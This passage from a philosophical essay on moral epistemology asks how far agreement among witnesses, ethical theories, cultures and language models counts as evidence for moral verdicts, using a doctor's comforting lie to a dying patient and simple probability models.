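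A coherent set of beliefs can also be false. Before the telescope, the belief that the earth doesn't move fit with the observations that stones fall straight down and that the stars appeared fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes a general version of this objection from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that for any coherent set of beliefs there are equally coherent sets that contradict it.

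Hudson's advice is still useful in the doctor's case, because following it means asking each source the question it can answer best. The patient knows whether she would have wanted the truth. An oncologist can say what she might have done with the warning, and a nurse may know whether the doctor lied to spare her or to avoid an unpleasant conversation. Hudson suggests that members of one social group may notice a property that others miss. Most of these answers concern ordinary facts, which other people can check. Someone still has to judge whether those facts make the lie wrong, and that judgment can be compared only with other judgments.

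### Ten witnesses and a licence plate

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave an example in which we seem to need hardly any assumption about reliability to learn from agreement. Several independent witnesses say that John Doe was near the scene of a crime, and they agree on what he wore, what he carried and the licence number of the cab he came in. Salmon thought their agreement would greatly increase our confidence even if none of them was particularly reliable.

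Hudson uses a version in which ten witnesses report a plate of six random letters and digits. Each character has 36 possibilities, so there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible plates. If all ten witnesses were guessing, the chance that the other nine would match the first would be about 1 in 10⁸⁴. If the question were only whether the cab was there, that chance would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Ten people answering a thousand yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would, on average, be unanimous on about two.

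A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a question has k possible answers, all equally probable at the start. Each source gives the right answer with probability p, and when it errs, it picks one of the k − 1 wrong answers at random. If n sources that err independently all give the same answer, the odds that this answer is right are

odds = [p / (1 − p)]ⁿ × (k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹

If the answer is right, they all give it with probability pⁿ. If some other answer is right, they all give this one with probability [(1 − p) / (k − 1)]ⁿ, and there are k − 1 other answers that could be right. Dividing pⁿ by (k − 1) × [(1 − p) / (k − 1)]ⁿ gives the formula.

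| Possible answers | Two sources agree, each right 60% of the time | Three sources agree, each right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 87% | 12% |
| 24 | 98% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Sources that are right only 20 percent of the time can be good evidence when a question has 24 possible answers, because random guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 20 percent accuracy would be worse than random guessing, which is right about half the time.

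Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss a related form of reasoning that they call "too odd not to be true". When several independent witnesses give the same report, it can warrant more confidence if it was initially less plausible. In a later paper on coherence, Bovens and Hartmann (2005) note that any overlap between two sufficiently specific reports is surprising. The confidence comes from the number of ways the witnesses could have gone wrong, though, not from implausibility itself. If that number stays the same, a less plausible report ends up less probable.

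Hudson isn't quite right that, with so many possible plates, we needn't assume that the witnesses do better than chance. If p is 1/k, as it is for guessers, the formula returns the odds we started with, so a match among ten guessers would be no evidence about the plate. The match is impressive because it makes guessing so implausible as an explanation.

Agreement can have other explanations, however. Hudson imagines that the driver has a trick plate, which can display false characters to fool the police. All ten witnesses see it clearly, and they agree because their eyes work in similar ways and they know the same letters and digits, but they are wrong about the cab's real number. Hudson concludes that their agreement shows only what they believe the number to be. It seems also to show what the plate displayed, since ten people would not invent the same string, but it can't show that the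 display matched the cab's registration. If one cab in a thousand has a trick plate, we can be about 99.9 percent sure of the registered number. Another hundred witnesses would not make us any surer, but a clerk with access to the register could settle it.

The example suggests a limit on what agreement in ethics can show. If many sources pick the same moral answer from a large number of possible ones, something other than luck is leading them to it. That could be the act's wrongness, or some feature of the act that seems wrong to all of them but isn't.

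### Rankings and reasons

Surveys often ask people whether an act is right or wrong, so their answers can easily match by chance. Suppose sources instead rank four things the doctor might have done: tell the patient the truth, ask how much she wants to know, change the subject, or lie. There are 24 possible orders, and ten sources ranking at random would all match about once in 2.6 trillion trials.

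That figure exaggerates the benefit, because people don't choose rankings at random even when they are wrong. Suppose habit leads people to one order 70 percent of the time whatever the truth, and the remaining 30 percent is spread evenly over the other 23 orders. Two such people will match with probability 0.7² + 23 × (0.3 / 23)², or about 0.49. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would match half the time, so the 24 possible rankings rule out accidental matches no better than a yes-or-no question does. Rankings are more useful where habit gives little guidance, for example on whether changing the subject is worse than leaving the decision to the patient's family.

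Verdicts on several versions of a case can also be combined into one more detailed answer. Ten versions allow 1,024 possible patterns of "wrong" and "not wrong". Two sources that condemn the doctor in every version may simply share a rule against lying. Their agreement is harder to explain away if they condemn the doctor in the same seven versions and excuse the doctor in the other three.

Asking for reasons as well as verdicts can help explain why sources agree. If two sources both say that the patient lost the chance to plan her last months, their agreement is less likely to be luck than if they had only said "wrong". But they may both have learned this reason from the same textbook. Teachers detect copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake. Similarly, if two language models give a reason in nearly the same words, or both mention the same irrelevant detail, the most likely explanation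 is that they learned from the same text.

When people give different reasons for the same verdict, they are less likely to have copied it. But they can still all be wrong, as were those who believed for different reasons that the earth was the center of the universe. People who have already settled on a verdict can usually find a reason for it, and they may find different ones.

### Nothing to check a moral source against

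Ethics has no register of correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether a source of moral judgments does better than chance. The obvious test uses moral claims we are sure of, such as that it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, thinks that moral realists could plausibly count some simple moral truths as part of our evidence, alongside simple truths of logic and arithmetic. If so, we could use those truths to calibrate a source. But getting easy cases right is weak evidence that a source will get hard ones right. Someone who doubts our confident judgments can also object that the test shows only how closely the source's judgments match ours.

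We also cannot measure accuracy by how often sources agree. Two sources that err independently on yes-or-no questions will agree on 68 percent of them if each is right 80 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but also if each is right only 20 percent of the time. When there are more possible answers, frequent agreement does show that something other than chance is producing it, but the cause could be a widespread error.

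Sources can agree about which things belong to a category even when the category is not a real kind. Hudson invents a kind of animal made up of all horses and all dogs. Genetic tests, visible features and expert opinion would agree on which animals belong to it, although there is no such kind. Error theorists could likewise say that sources agree on which acts are wrong although there is no such property as wrongness.

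Some philosophers deny that we need to show that a source is reliable before we can rely on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Copp's comparison with recognising a dollar bill, which most people can do very well without knowing what makes a piece of paper a dollar. Copp holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it is in fact reliable, and that the best of us have a reliable moral sensitivity. People with this sensitivity notice the relevant features of a situation, draw the right conclusion and are moved to act on it. Sinnott-Armstrong sees no good grounds for believing in a faculty that justifies our basic moral beliefs, and thinks that insisting on one is dogmatic. The comparison is also imperfect, because a bank can test a suspicious dollar and there is no obvious equivalent for a moral judgment. Even if Copp is right, his view doesn't settle how much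 weight to give a panel's verdicts.

Perception has a similar problem. Schechter points out that we can't explain why perception is reliable without relying on what we have learned by perceiving, because the science of eyesight rests on what people have seen. But a person who misjudges a step will stumble, and it is harder to name a comparable surprise that would reveal a mistaken moral view.

Another argument is that people's moral judgments must be at least minimally reliable, because anyone whose opinions strayed too far from the moral truth would no longer be using moral concepts. Schechter replies that a person could stay within that limit and still often be wrong.

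Better evidence might come from seeing what people think once the influences that distort their judgment are removed. Risberg and Tersman (2019), in *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, quote Derek Parfit's remark that if people would still have deeply conflicting beliefs in ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain the view that we can recognise moral truths by intuition. They think a failure to agree would be enough to challenge that view, even if some people suspended judgment rather than disagreeing.

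If failure to agree in such conditions would make it less probable that people can recognise moral truths, then agreement must make it more probable, because an observation can lower the probability of a hypothesis only if its absence would raise it. The increase may be small, since the agreement could also come from a bias that nobody thought to remove.

### The proton and the burning cat

Harman (1977) criticises the second premise in *Ethics and observation* by comparing two beliefs formed on the spot. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton caused the trail. To explain the other thought, we need the children, the cat, the fire and the onlooker's moral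 upbringing. Harman argues that whether the act really is wrong appears to be irrelevant to that explanation.

He distinguishes two meanings of "observation". One is what the onlooker thinks, that this act is wrong, which could support a general principle against causing needless suffering. The other is the fact that the onlooker thinks it, which seems to be evidence only about the onlooker. Arguments from agreement use the second kind, because what we know about each source is that it gave a certain verdict.

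MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon. He says that if a fact is irrelevant to explaining an outcome, we should expect the same outcome without that fact. But if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been engaged in pointless cruelty, and the onlooker would probably not have condemned them. Likewise, if slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. Sturgeon grants that a particular person can fail this test. For example, someone who hates children and condemns whatever they do isn't responding to wrongness.

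Harman may have meant a different test, in which only the wrongness is missing and everything else, including the cat's pain, stays the same. The onlooker would still condemn the children. Sturgeon answers that the physicist would fail a test like this too. If her theories were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen a proton.

It seems to me that which test matters depends on what we are unsure about.

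If a nurse who was in the room says that the doctor treated the patient badly, and we don't know what happened, Sturgeon's first test is the right one. She probably would not have said this if the doctor had behaved well, so her verdict is evidence about what the doctor did. But in the case put to the language models, everyone knows what the doctor did. The doubt is about whether a lie told for a patient's comfort is wrong, with all the ordinary facts held fixed, and that calls for the second test. The comparison with physics helps less here, because a physicist with mistaken theories can expect some later observation to contradict them, and it is hard to say what would contradict a mistaken moral principle.

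Schechter adds that we can explain Sturgeon's examples without moral facts. Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his actions without mention of depravity, and the suffering that slavery caused explains why people opposed it.

Some naturalists, who think that moral facts are part of the natural world, have an easier answer. If rightness is the property of satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible, it can cause beliefs as other natural properties do. The patient's frustrated wishes could then produce a nurse's verdict much as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. But we would first have to know that rightness is that property, which is at least as controversial as the verdict on the doctor.

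### A third fact behind the truth and the belief

A belief can be good evidence of a fact that did not cause it. In Schechter's example, someone sees a pot of water on the stove and knows that it will boil. The boiling hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused the belief, but the heat of the stove accounts for both.

David Enoch hopes to explain moral knowledge in a similar way. He believes in objective moral truths that are not part of the natural world. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) argues that the hardest task for such a view is to explain why our moral beliefs correlate with those truths. The philosopher Sharon Street had argued that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favoring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if they matched truths that don't depend on us.

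Enoch replies with his own evolutionary explanation, which Schechter summarises. Selection encouraged our ancestors to think well of behaviour that helped them survive. Survival is usually good, so behaviour that promotes it usually is too. Facts about what promotes survival therefore help explain both why we hold these beliefs and why they are true.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is itself a moral claim. Schechter thinks this is allowed, because Street's challenge is to explain how our beliefs could be reliable, not to prove that they are. Schechter also notes that the account may not explain why what natural selection promotes should be good.

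To use verdicts as measurements, we need a possible explanation of how they track the truth and an estimate of how far to trust that explanation. Suppose we are 60 percent confident in one. If it is right, each source condemns a guilty doctor with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2. If it is wrong, each source condemns half the time regardless of the truth. The likelihood ratio for one condemnation is then (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), so a source is about 2.1 times as likely to condemn a guilty doctor as an innocent one.

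More sources help only up to a point, because they all depend on the same account of people's moral beliefs. Suppose this account has a 0.6 probability of being true. If it is true and the sources err independently, the majority of a large panel is almost always correct. If it is false, the panel as a whole is equally likely to condemn or excuse, whatever the truth. A majority for condemnation is then about (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.2, or 4, times as likely when the act is wrong as when it is not, however large the panel. Adding language models would not remove this limit, since they learned from people whose beliefs the account is meant to explain.

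Enoch's account also fits some verdicts better than others. It is easy to see why selection would favour thinking well of people who feed their children, but much less clear how survival is connected to a verdict on telling a cancer patient a comforting lie.

### Agreement about numbers

Numbers don't cause beliefs either, yet agreement in mathematics is excellent evidence. If ten people separately multiply 3,847 by 962 on paper and all get 3,700,814, we should believe them. There were millions of possible wrong answers, and slips in arithmetic tend to scatter. Each person also followed steps that the others can check. Few people have anything to gain from a particular answer, which Enoch thinks is part of why there is less disagreement in mathematics than in ethics.

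Harman points out that scientists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. He thinks we never seem to need purely moral assumptions to explain what we observe.

Schechter notes that realists about mathematics and logic face the same question about reliability as moral realists, and finds it implausible that we should give up realism about all of these subjects. This is a good reason to doubt that agreement is evidence only where facts cause beliefs. But agreement in ethics may still be weaker evidence than agreement in arithmetic, which has other advantages.

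Some questions in ethics do share them. Whether a principle implies that the doctor acted wrongly is largely a matter of logic, and people can check one another's reasoning. Deciding whether to accept the principle is more like choosing axioms. Some philosophers of mathematics hold that every consistent theory correctly describes some part of mathematical reality. Schechter describes a moral counterpart to this view, under which even a society that thinks pointless suffering is wrong except on Tuesdays would be right about its own version of wrongness. The reliability of moral judgments would then be easy to explain, but agreement would show only that the sources were using the same version of wrongness.

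### Agreement without independent moral facts

Constructivists need less from their sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version that appeals to what fully rational, unbiased and well-informed people would agree on. Investigators can partly test whether actual agreement is a good guide to what such people would agree on by telling respondents more about what the patient lost, or excluding anyone with something to gain, and seeing whether the verdict changes. It is unclear whether a language model's agreement could also count, but a model could still help predict what such people would say.

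Constructivism also changes which shared assumptions count as faults. Suppose nearly everyone strongly dislikes being deceived. For a realist, this dislike might be a bias that makes lying seem worse than it is, whereas for a constructivist it may be part of what makes lying wrong, if it would survive full information and careful thought. But Schechter points out that the problem of reliability can return in another form. Moral truths could depend on our minds in many different ways, so a constructivist still has to explain why they depend on our minds in a way that makes most of our present moral beliefs true.

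For expressivists, a moral judgment expresses an attitude. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this approach, held that telling someone "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that they stole the money and shows disapproval of it. Harman says that expecting such judgments to explain observations is like expecting "Alas!" to explain them.

Later expressivists leave more room for moral error. Simon Blackburn tries to justify our habit of talking as if moral judgments stated facts, and Allan Gibbard takes them to express acceptance of norms. An expressivist of this kind might wonder whether her disapproval of the doctor would survive better information or comes only from her upbringing. If people with very different upbringings also disapprove after learning more about the case, that is some evidence that hers would survive. She can use the same calculations as a realist, with "my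 disapproval would survive better information" as the hypothesis, and she also has to watch for shared faults.

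## Ethical theories, intuitions and traditions as lines of evidence

Consequentialism, Kantianism, contractualism and virtue ethics disagree about what makes an act wrong, but they often lead to the same advice. Suppose a doctor lies to a dying cancer patient about her prognosis. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, could object that the patient lost the chance to plan her last months and that other patients will stop believing good news. A Kantian could object that the doctor bypassed the patient's reason. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and a patient could reasonably reject one that lets doctors lie to her about her own body. Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is what a virtuous person would do, and an honest doctor would have told her the truth.

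Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, ask what could justify feeling surer of a moral verdict because many ethical theories support it. They argue that the significance of such agreement is harder to explain than most people would think, even on the non-sceptical assumptions common in moral epistemology.

An ethical theory's verdict depends only on its principles and the facts of the case, unlike a thermometer's reading, which depends on the temperature, whatever its maker believed. The verdict is evidence only if we have some reason to think that the principles are true, or that they tend to give right answers even though they are false. The usual reason is that the theory fits our intuitions, which the other theories also rely on.

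### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides," because the best versions of their theories imply the same principles about which acts are wrong.

*In Search of the Trinity* (Baumann 2021) traces the project to Parfit's view of disagreement. Parfit believed that we can't rationally keep a view if people as well informed and reliable as we are reject it and we have no reason to think the error is theirs. Baumann conjectures that Parfit considered Kantians and contractualists his equals in this sense, and so saw no point in simply arguing that they were wrong.

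Parfit's argument compares principles rather than single acts. His Kantian follows the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. His rule consequentialist follows the principles that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Parfit argues that the principles with the best results are the only ones everyone could rationally will, so the Kantian and the rule consequentialist must follow the same principles. He adds that these are very probably also the only principles that no one could reasonably reject, the test in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. A principle that let doctors tell comforting lies might fail all three tests, because if everyone accepted it, no patient could rely on good news.

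The hardest step in Parfit's argument is from the principles with the best results to the principles everyone could rationally will. A principle may have the best results overall and still badly harm one person. Parfit thinks that person could rationally will it anyway, because he holds that our reasons to favour ourselves and those close to us never outweigh our impartial reasons. *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion*, a German essay on Parfit, argues that the whole thesis depends on accepting his account of reasons. If that is right, the three schools did not reach their agreement separately, because they agree only after someone adds the same disputed premise about reasons.

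Scanlon objected that Parfit's Kantian isn't very Kantian, since Kant derived reasons from rationality, while Parfit does the reverse. Crisp (2020), in *Are We Climbing the Same Mountain?*, has doubts about the consequentialist side. Far fewer consequentialists have accepted rule consequentialism than act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. Crisp thinks this is probably because rule consequentialism contains Kantian elements with little direct connection to well-being. So Parfit may have reconciled Kantians with the consequentialists who were already closest to them. An act consequentialist might still excuse the doctor if the patient died in peace before finding out.

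Crisp accepts that very different theories could agree in practice. An egoist might keep the ordinary moral rules to avoid guilt and punishment, and a consequentialist because keeping them is the best strategy for everyone's good. A deontologist, who holds that there is more to ethics than producing the best outcome, might keep them because they are binding in themselves. But Crisp expects complete agreement to be very rare, and he thinks agreement about explanations is conceptually impossible.

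The freedom to choose which version of a theory to consult also makes agreement weaker evidence. *The independence of medical ethics* notes that two centuries of work on Kantianism and utilitarianism have mainly produced more versions of each. Suppose three theories each have ten versions, and each version has an even chance of condemning the doctor, independently of the rest. The chance that every theory has at least one version that condemns him is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)³, or 99.7 percent. The chance that every theory has at least one that excuses him is the same. Parfit looked for the most plausible versions, but he also hoped to find agreement, and someone without that hope might have picked different ones.

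### Three theories or one

Baumann grants that Parfit's argument works and asks how many theories it leaves. He thinks either answer is bad for Parfit.

If three theories are left, they agree about which acts are wrong but not about why. Baumann takes this distinction from Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who separate a theory's verdicts from its account of the reasons behind them. He compares this to sixteenth-century astronomy, when the Copernican and Ptolemaic systems could both account for the available observations but contradicted each other about what moves. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory is true.

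Baumann builds a sceptical argument from this. If two moral theories account for exactly the same evidence, it is equally reasonable to believe either, so we have no reason to call one true and the other false. If they also contradict each other, they can't both be true, so we should consider neither true. Baumann admits that several of these steps are controversial. For example, two theories with the same verdicts may not be equally believable if one is much simpler. But he aims the argument only at Parfit, whose strict view of disagreement already commits him to its most controversial steps.

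Parfit could reply that agreement about verdicts is enough. Baumann doubts this, partly because Parfit himself held that there must be no deep and widespread moral disagreement in ideal conditions, and few moral disagreements are deeper than those about why acts are wrong. Baumann also asks why we should trust our verdicts if we don't know what explains them.

This last worry seems too strong. An astronomer could trust a predicted position for Mars if Copernican and Ptolemaic tables agreed on it, without deciding whether the earth moved. Similarly, evidence that can't settle which moral theory is true may still support the verdicts the theories share. But astronomers had checked both sets of tables against the sky, while moral theories have been checked only against intuitions.

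The other possibility is that only one theory is left. Parfit combined his three tests in what he called the Triple Theory, on which an act is wrong just when some principle that passes all three tests disallows it. He described it as one-third consequentialist. Baumann replies that it isn't consequentialist at all, because consequentialists explain wrongness by outcomes and Parfit says that the Triple Theory doesn't. The three tests also seem to give rival explanations rather than partial ones, since each test picks out the whole set of principles by itself. Merging the theories also reduces the number of lines of evidence, because a single theory gives a single verdict about the doctor, however many traditions contributed to the theory.

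### Theories fitted to the same intuitions

*Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (Baumann, 2022) observes that much everyday work in ethics is showing that one theory accounts better than another for our intuitions about particular cases. If philosophers test every theory against the same intuitions, the theories that survive will agree about those cases, even where the intuitions are mistaken.

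Suppose the common intuition condemns the doctor with probability 0.7 if the doctor acted wrongly and 0.3 if not. Its likelihood ratio is then about 2.3. Several theories also condemn the doctor. To keep the example simple, suppose that no theory ever rejects a correct intuition, and let k be the chance that at least one of them rejects a mistaken one. The ratio for the intuition and all the theories together is

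LR = 0.7 / [0.3 × (1 − k)]

The last column of the table assumes that H, the hypothesis that the doctor acted wrongly, starts at 50 percent.

| Chance that some theory rejects a mistaken intuition (k) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 96% |

The formula does not include the number of theories. Twenty theories add no evidence if their defenders always revise them to fit the intuition, but a single theory that would have rejected half of all mistaken intuitions doubles the ratio. So the theories worth consulting are those whose defenders sometimes accept unpopular conclusions, as Singer and Unger do about famine relief.

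Crisp points out that act consequentialists, despite their reputation for accepting such conclusions, often end up defending the common view. They say that slavery, torture and hanging innocent people are wrong because strategies that avoid such things have the best long-term results. Most utilitarians also advise people to follow the rules of common-sense morality, with some caution, because they think constantly trying to maximise well-being would probably produce less of it. A utilitarian who condemns the doctor for breaking a useful rule is largely repeating a common-sense verdict, and adding the claim that the rule is useful, which is partly a factual matter.

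Many philosophers think the proper method of ethics is to adjust our principles to suit our judgments about cases, and our judgments to suit our principles, until the two fit together. John Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. Crisp repeats an old objection to such methods, that each belief gets its credibility from the others and none has any to begin with. He would give priority to ethical beliefs that are plausible in themselves. He notes that common-sense beliefs vary greatly between times and places, result from biological and cultural evolution, and often arise from dubious power relationships.

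Norman Daniels offered another remedy in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). In a wide equilibrium we also use background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality does for a society, to choose between sets of principles. Daniels saw that this would be pointless if the background theories only restated our judgments about cases, so he required them to have support beyond the judgments we use to test the principles. That support may include moral judgments, as long as a significant part of them are different from the ones used to test the principles.

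A theory of persons might include the claim, for instance, that making and revising plans is central to a human life. Its support could come from psychology and from judgments about schooling or forced marriage, none of which concern doctors. If the theory supports a principle against deceiving patients, that principle has support that does not come from the intuition about the doctor. The theory could also give its defenders grounds to reject that intuition if it were mistaken, which would raise k. However, the requirement does not guarantee independence, because valuing self-direction very highly may shape people's judgments about both forced marriage and medical deception. If they overvalue it, both sets of judgments will be wrong.

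### Revising a theory until it agrees

Philosophers also revise their theories in response to one another. In *Looking back and ahead*, Baumann considers the hypothesis that the verdicts of rival theories have converged over decades of dispute because theorists on each side kept adapting to the other side's objections. His most striking example is consequentializing, in which a theorist changes a consequentialist theory's account of which outcomes are good until the theory yields the same verdicts as a rival.

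Suppose a consequentialist who counts only comfort and distress approves of the doctor's lie, and a critic objects. The consequentialist can add deception to the list of bad outcomes, so that the theory condemns the lie. The critic then describes a doctor who could tell one lie to prevent two colleagues from lying. A theory that merely counts lies would recommend telling it, while many deontologists would forbid it. So the consequentialist ranks outcomes from the doctor's own point of view, where the doctor's own lie is worse than two lies by other people. The consequentialist theory now agrees with those deontologists about this case as well.

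Crisp says that such a theory is no longer deontological, even if it matches a deontological theory in practice. In his example, a rule to keep promises because that is right requires the same actions as a rule to avoid any act that results in one's having broken a promise, but the two rules explain those actions differently. If a theorist can match almost any set of verdicts in this way, the revised theory will condemn the doctor whenever the original does, whether or not the doctor acted wrongly. Once we know the original theory's verdict, the revised theory's verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence.

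Some revisions are more informative than this. If an objection persuaded consequentialists to give up a conclusion they had long defended, that is some evidence that the objection was good. But such objections usually appeal to an intuition about a case, so we have to be careful not to count that intuition twice.

Researchers have not settled whether the theories are growing more alike. Uppsala University's *Hidden Convergence in Ethics* is a research project on whether the most advanced versions of the traditions are becoming more similar despite the apparent stalemate. A talk announced by Umeå University, based on work with Olle Risberg and Folke Tersman, proposes a measure of the distance between ethical theories. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the theories are converging. *The independence of medical ethics* reports no sign that ethicists are converging on one general theory.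 It describes how Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two leading medical ethicists, instead use mid-level principles compatible with several theories. They chose the principles to be compatible with both Kantianism and utilitarianism, so it is no surprise that Kantians and utilitarians can both accept them.

### If at most one theory is correct

The theories contradict one another about what makes acts wrong, so at most one can be wholly correct. Their agreement can still be evidence, as it was in Harris's room with at most one true witness. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker 2016) uses the mathematics of voting to prove a related result for scientific methods.

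Their model comes from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted to know what Black households in Philadelphia earned in the 1890s. No written accounts were available, so he used four methods: what the family said, the average pay in their occupations, their estimates of working time lost, and the appearance of the home. He didn't fully trust any of them, so he used three or more to place a household in an income bracket. Heesen and colleagues use the term "Du Boisian diffidence" for a researcher's lack of confidence about which method, if any, to trust.

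In the model, each method picks one of several possible answers. A triangulator accepts the answer that the most methods pick, choosing at random among ties. A purist chooses one method and accepts its answer. Heesen and colleagues first suppose that every method is equally good and picks the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. For example, if there are three methods and four possible answers, and each method picks the right answer a third of the time and each wrong one two ninths of the time, the triangulator is right 29 times in 81, or about 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for the purist. As the number of methods grows, the triangulator's chance of being right approaches certainty.

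Heesen and colleagues then consider a much harder case for the triangulator, in which one method is always right and the other two guess at random. A purist who knew which method was right would always succeed, but a diffident purist, who picks a method at random, is right only half the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). The triangulator is right 9 times in 16. If the good method is right only a third of the time and the others still guess, the triangulator is right 41 times in 144 and the diffident purist 40. They prove that the triangulator beats the diffident purist in both situations whenever there are at least two guessing methods and two possible answers.

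If we replace the methods with three ethical theories, we can ask whether the doctor acted wrongly, a question with only two possible answers. If one theory is correct and the other two give random answers, the majority is right 75 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for a theory chosen at random.

This advantage depends on two assumptions that are doubtful in ethics. One is that the purist chooses a theory at random. Someone with a chance x of choosing the correct theory will be right with probability (1 + x)/2, which is better than the majority's 75 percent if x is more than one half. So a philosopher who has good reason to be 60 percent confident in Kantianism would do better to follow it than to follow the majority.

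The other assumption is that the methods err independently. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlation would remove the advantage, but we can work it out in this small case. Suppose the two false theories give the same guess with probability r and otherwise guess separately. The majority is then right with probability 0.75 − 0.25r, which is no better than picking one of the three theories at random once r reaches one third. If the false theories always match, they outvote the correct one whenever they are wrong, so the majority is right only half the time. For two false theories fitted to the same intuitions, r could easily be more than one third.

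Heesen and colleagues suggest that two approaches that almost always give the same answer should count as one. This is hard to apply in ethics because philosophers disagree about how many theories there are. Crisp thinks that virtue ethics is a version of deontology. He argues that a virtuous person helps a friend because it is generous, not because a virtuous person would do it. On his view, a panel that gives one vote each to virtue ethics and a deontological theory of duties gives deontology two votes.

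Unanimity is less vulnerable than a majority vote. If we knew that the correct theory was on the panel, any verdict that the whole panel accepted would have to be true, however closely the false theories copied one another. But perhaps nobody has thought of the correct theory yet. Let c be the chance that it is one of the three, and suppose again that false theories guess independently. If the doctor acted wrongly, all three condemn with probability c/4 + (1 − c)/8. If not, they do so only when the correct theory is missing, with probability (1 − c)/8. The likelihood ratio is therefore

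LR = (1 + c) / (1 − c)

The ratio is 3 if c is 0.5 and 9 if c is 0.8. If the false theories always match, it becomes 1/(1 − c), which is 2 and 5 for the same values of c. So agreement can be evidence even though the theories contradict one another. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the panel includes the correct theory and whether its defenders have left it unrevised. If they revise it whenever it conflicts with a common intuition, the panel will lack the correct theory in exactly the cases where the intuition is mistaken.

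### Agreement across cultures

Human traditions are less closely tied to philosophers' examples. As we saw, people everywhere seem to share core values such as benevolence but rank them differently. This agreement is much stronger evidence that benevolence matters than it is for any verdict about the doctor. Where doctors keep bad news from patients, people may care about honesty as much as anyone and still think a frightened patient needs kindness more.

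Different cultures are also not always independent sources of evidence. Two societies may share a custom because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because one borrowed it from the other, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. If ten countries condemn the doctor, but eight of them took their medical ethics from the same few foreign universities, the ten verdicts may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Agreement between two societies with little contact would be more informative.

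If societies that never met agree on a moral rule, local custom is an unlikely explanation. But these societies still share human nature, so their agreement could come from an evolved dislike of being deceived. It could also come from what moral rules do for a society. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes the idea that people may value agreement for its own sake and care less about what they agree on. A football team needs all its players in the same colour, but the choice of colour hardly matters. Similarly, people may come to accept the same moral rules because that makes it easier to live together.

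This kind of explanation can account for one society settling on a single rule, but it less easily explains why separate societies would settle on the same one. It can do so only if the rule is useful everywhere. A rule against lying may well be, since people who couldn't trust one another's words would find it hard to cooperate. Whether this explanation counts against the rule depends on one's view of ethics, since a rule consequentialist would say that the rule is correct because it is useful.

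### Agreement over time

Some philosophers think the strongest evidence comes from history. Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. Michael Huemer points out that beliefs about slavery, torture, war, democracy and women's suffrage have mostly changed in one direction for centuries, and that these changes have affected nearly every country. He thinks the simplest explanation of why people abolished slavery is that it was unjust.

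Hassan grants the history for the sake of argument but disputes the explanation. He lists several "arational" causes of agreement, meaning causes other than rational debate about what is true. A skilled or attractive speaker can persuade people with a bad argument. People also fear standing out. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgments converged when they had to describe the movement to a group.

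Power is another cause of moral agreement. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states had legal protection if they paid a special tax, which gave them a financial reason to adopt the rulers' outlook. In Scandinavia, between the eighth and twelfth centuries, nobles had a reason to convert because the Christians they met were wealthy. Their descendants could then hold the new norms sincerely, without any pressure. Hassan notes that tastes have converged too, and that nobody thinks reasoning led people around the world to wear the same brands of sneakers.

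Defenders of moral progress reply that explaining each case separately would make the general pattern a huge coincidence. Hassan answers that a single arational cause could lie behind the whole pattern. The philosopher Shaun Nichols holds that norms which fit our emotions are more likely to survive. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that oppressed people came to value equality and compassion out of resentment, because these values protected the weak and restrained the strong. Hassan argues that a value which spreads because it serves a purpose like this may keep spreading into new areas of life as people find better ways for it to serve that purpose.

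The speed of the change is also ambiguous evidence. Huemer stresses how quickly slavery disappeared across the world, but we would also expect this if a few powerful countries changed first and the rest copied them or gave in to them. Successive generations aren't separate sources either, because each learned most of its morality from the one before. A generation that rejects what its parents taught it may be better evidence than several that accept what they were taught.

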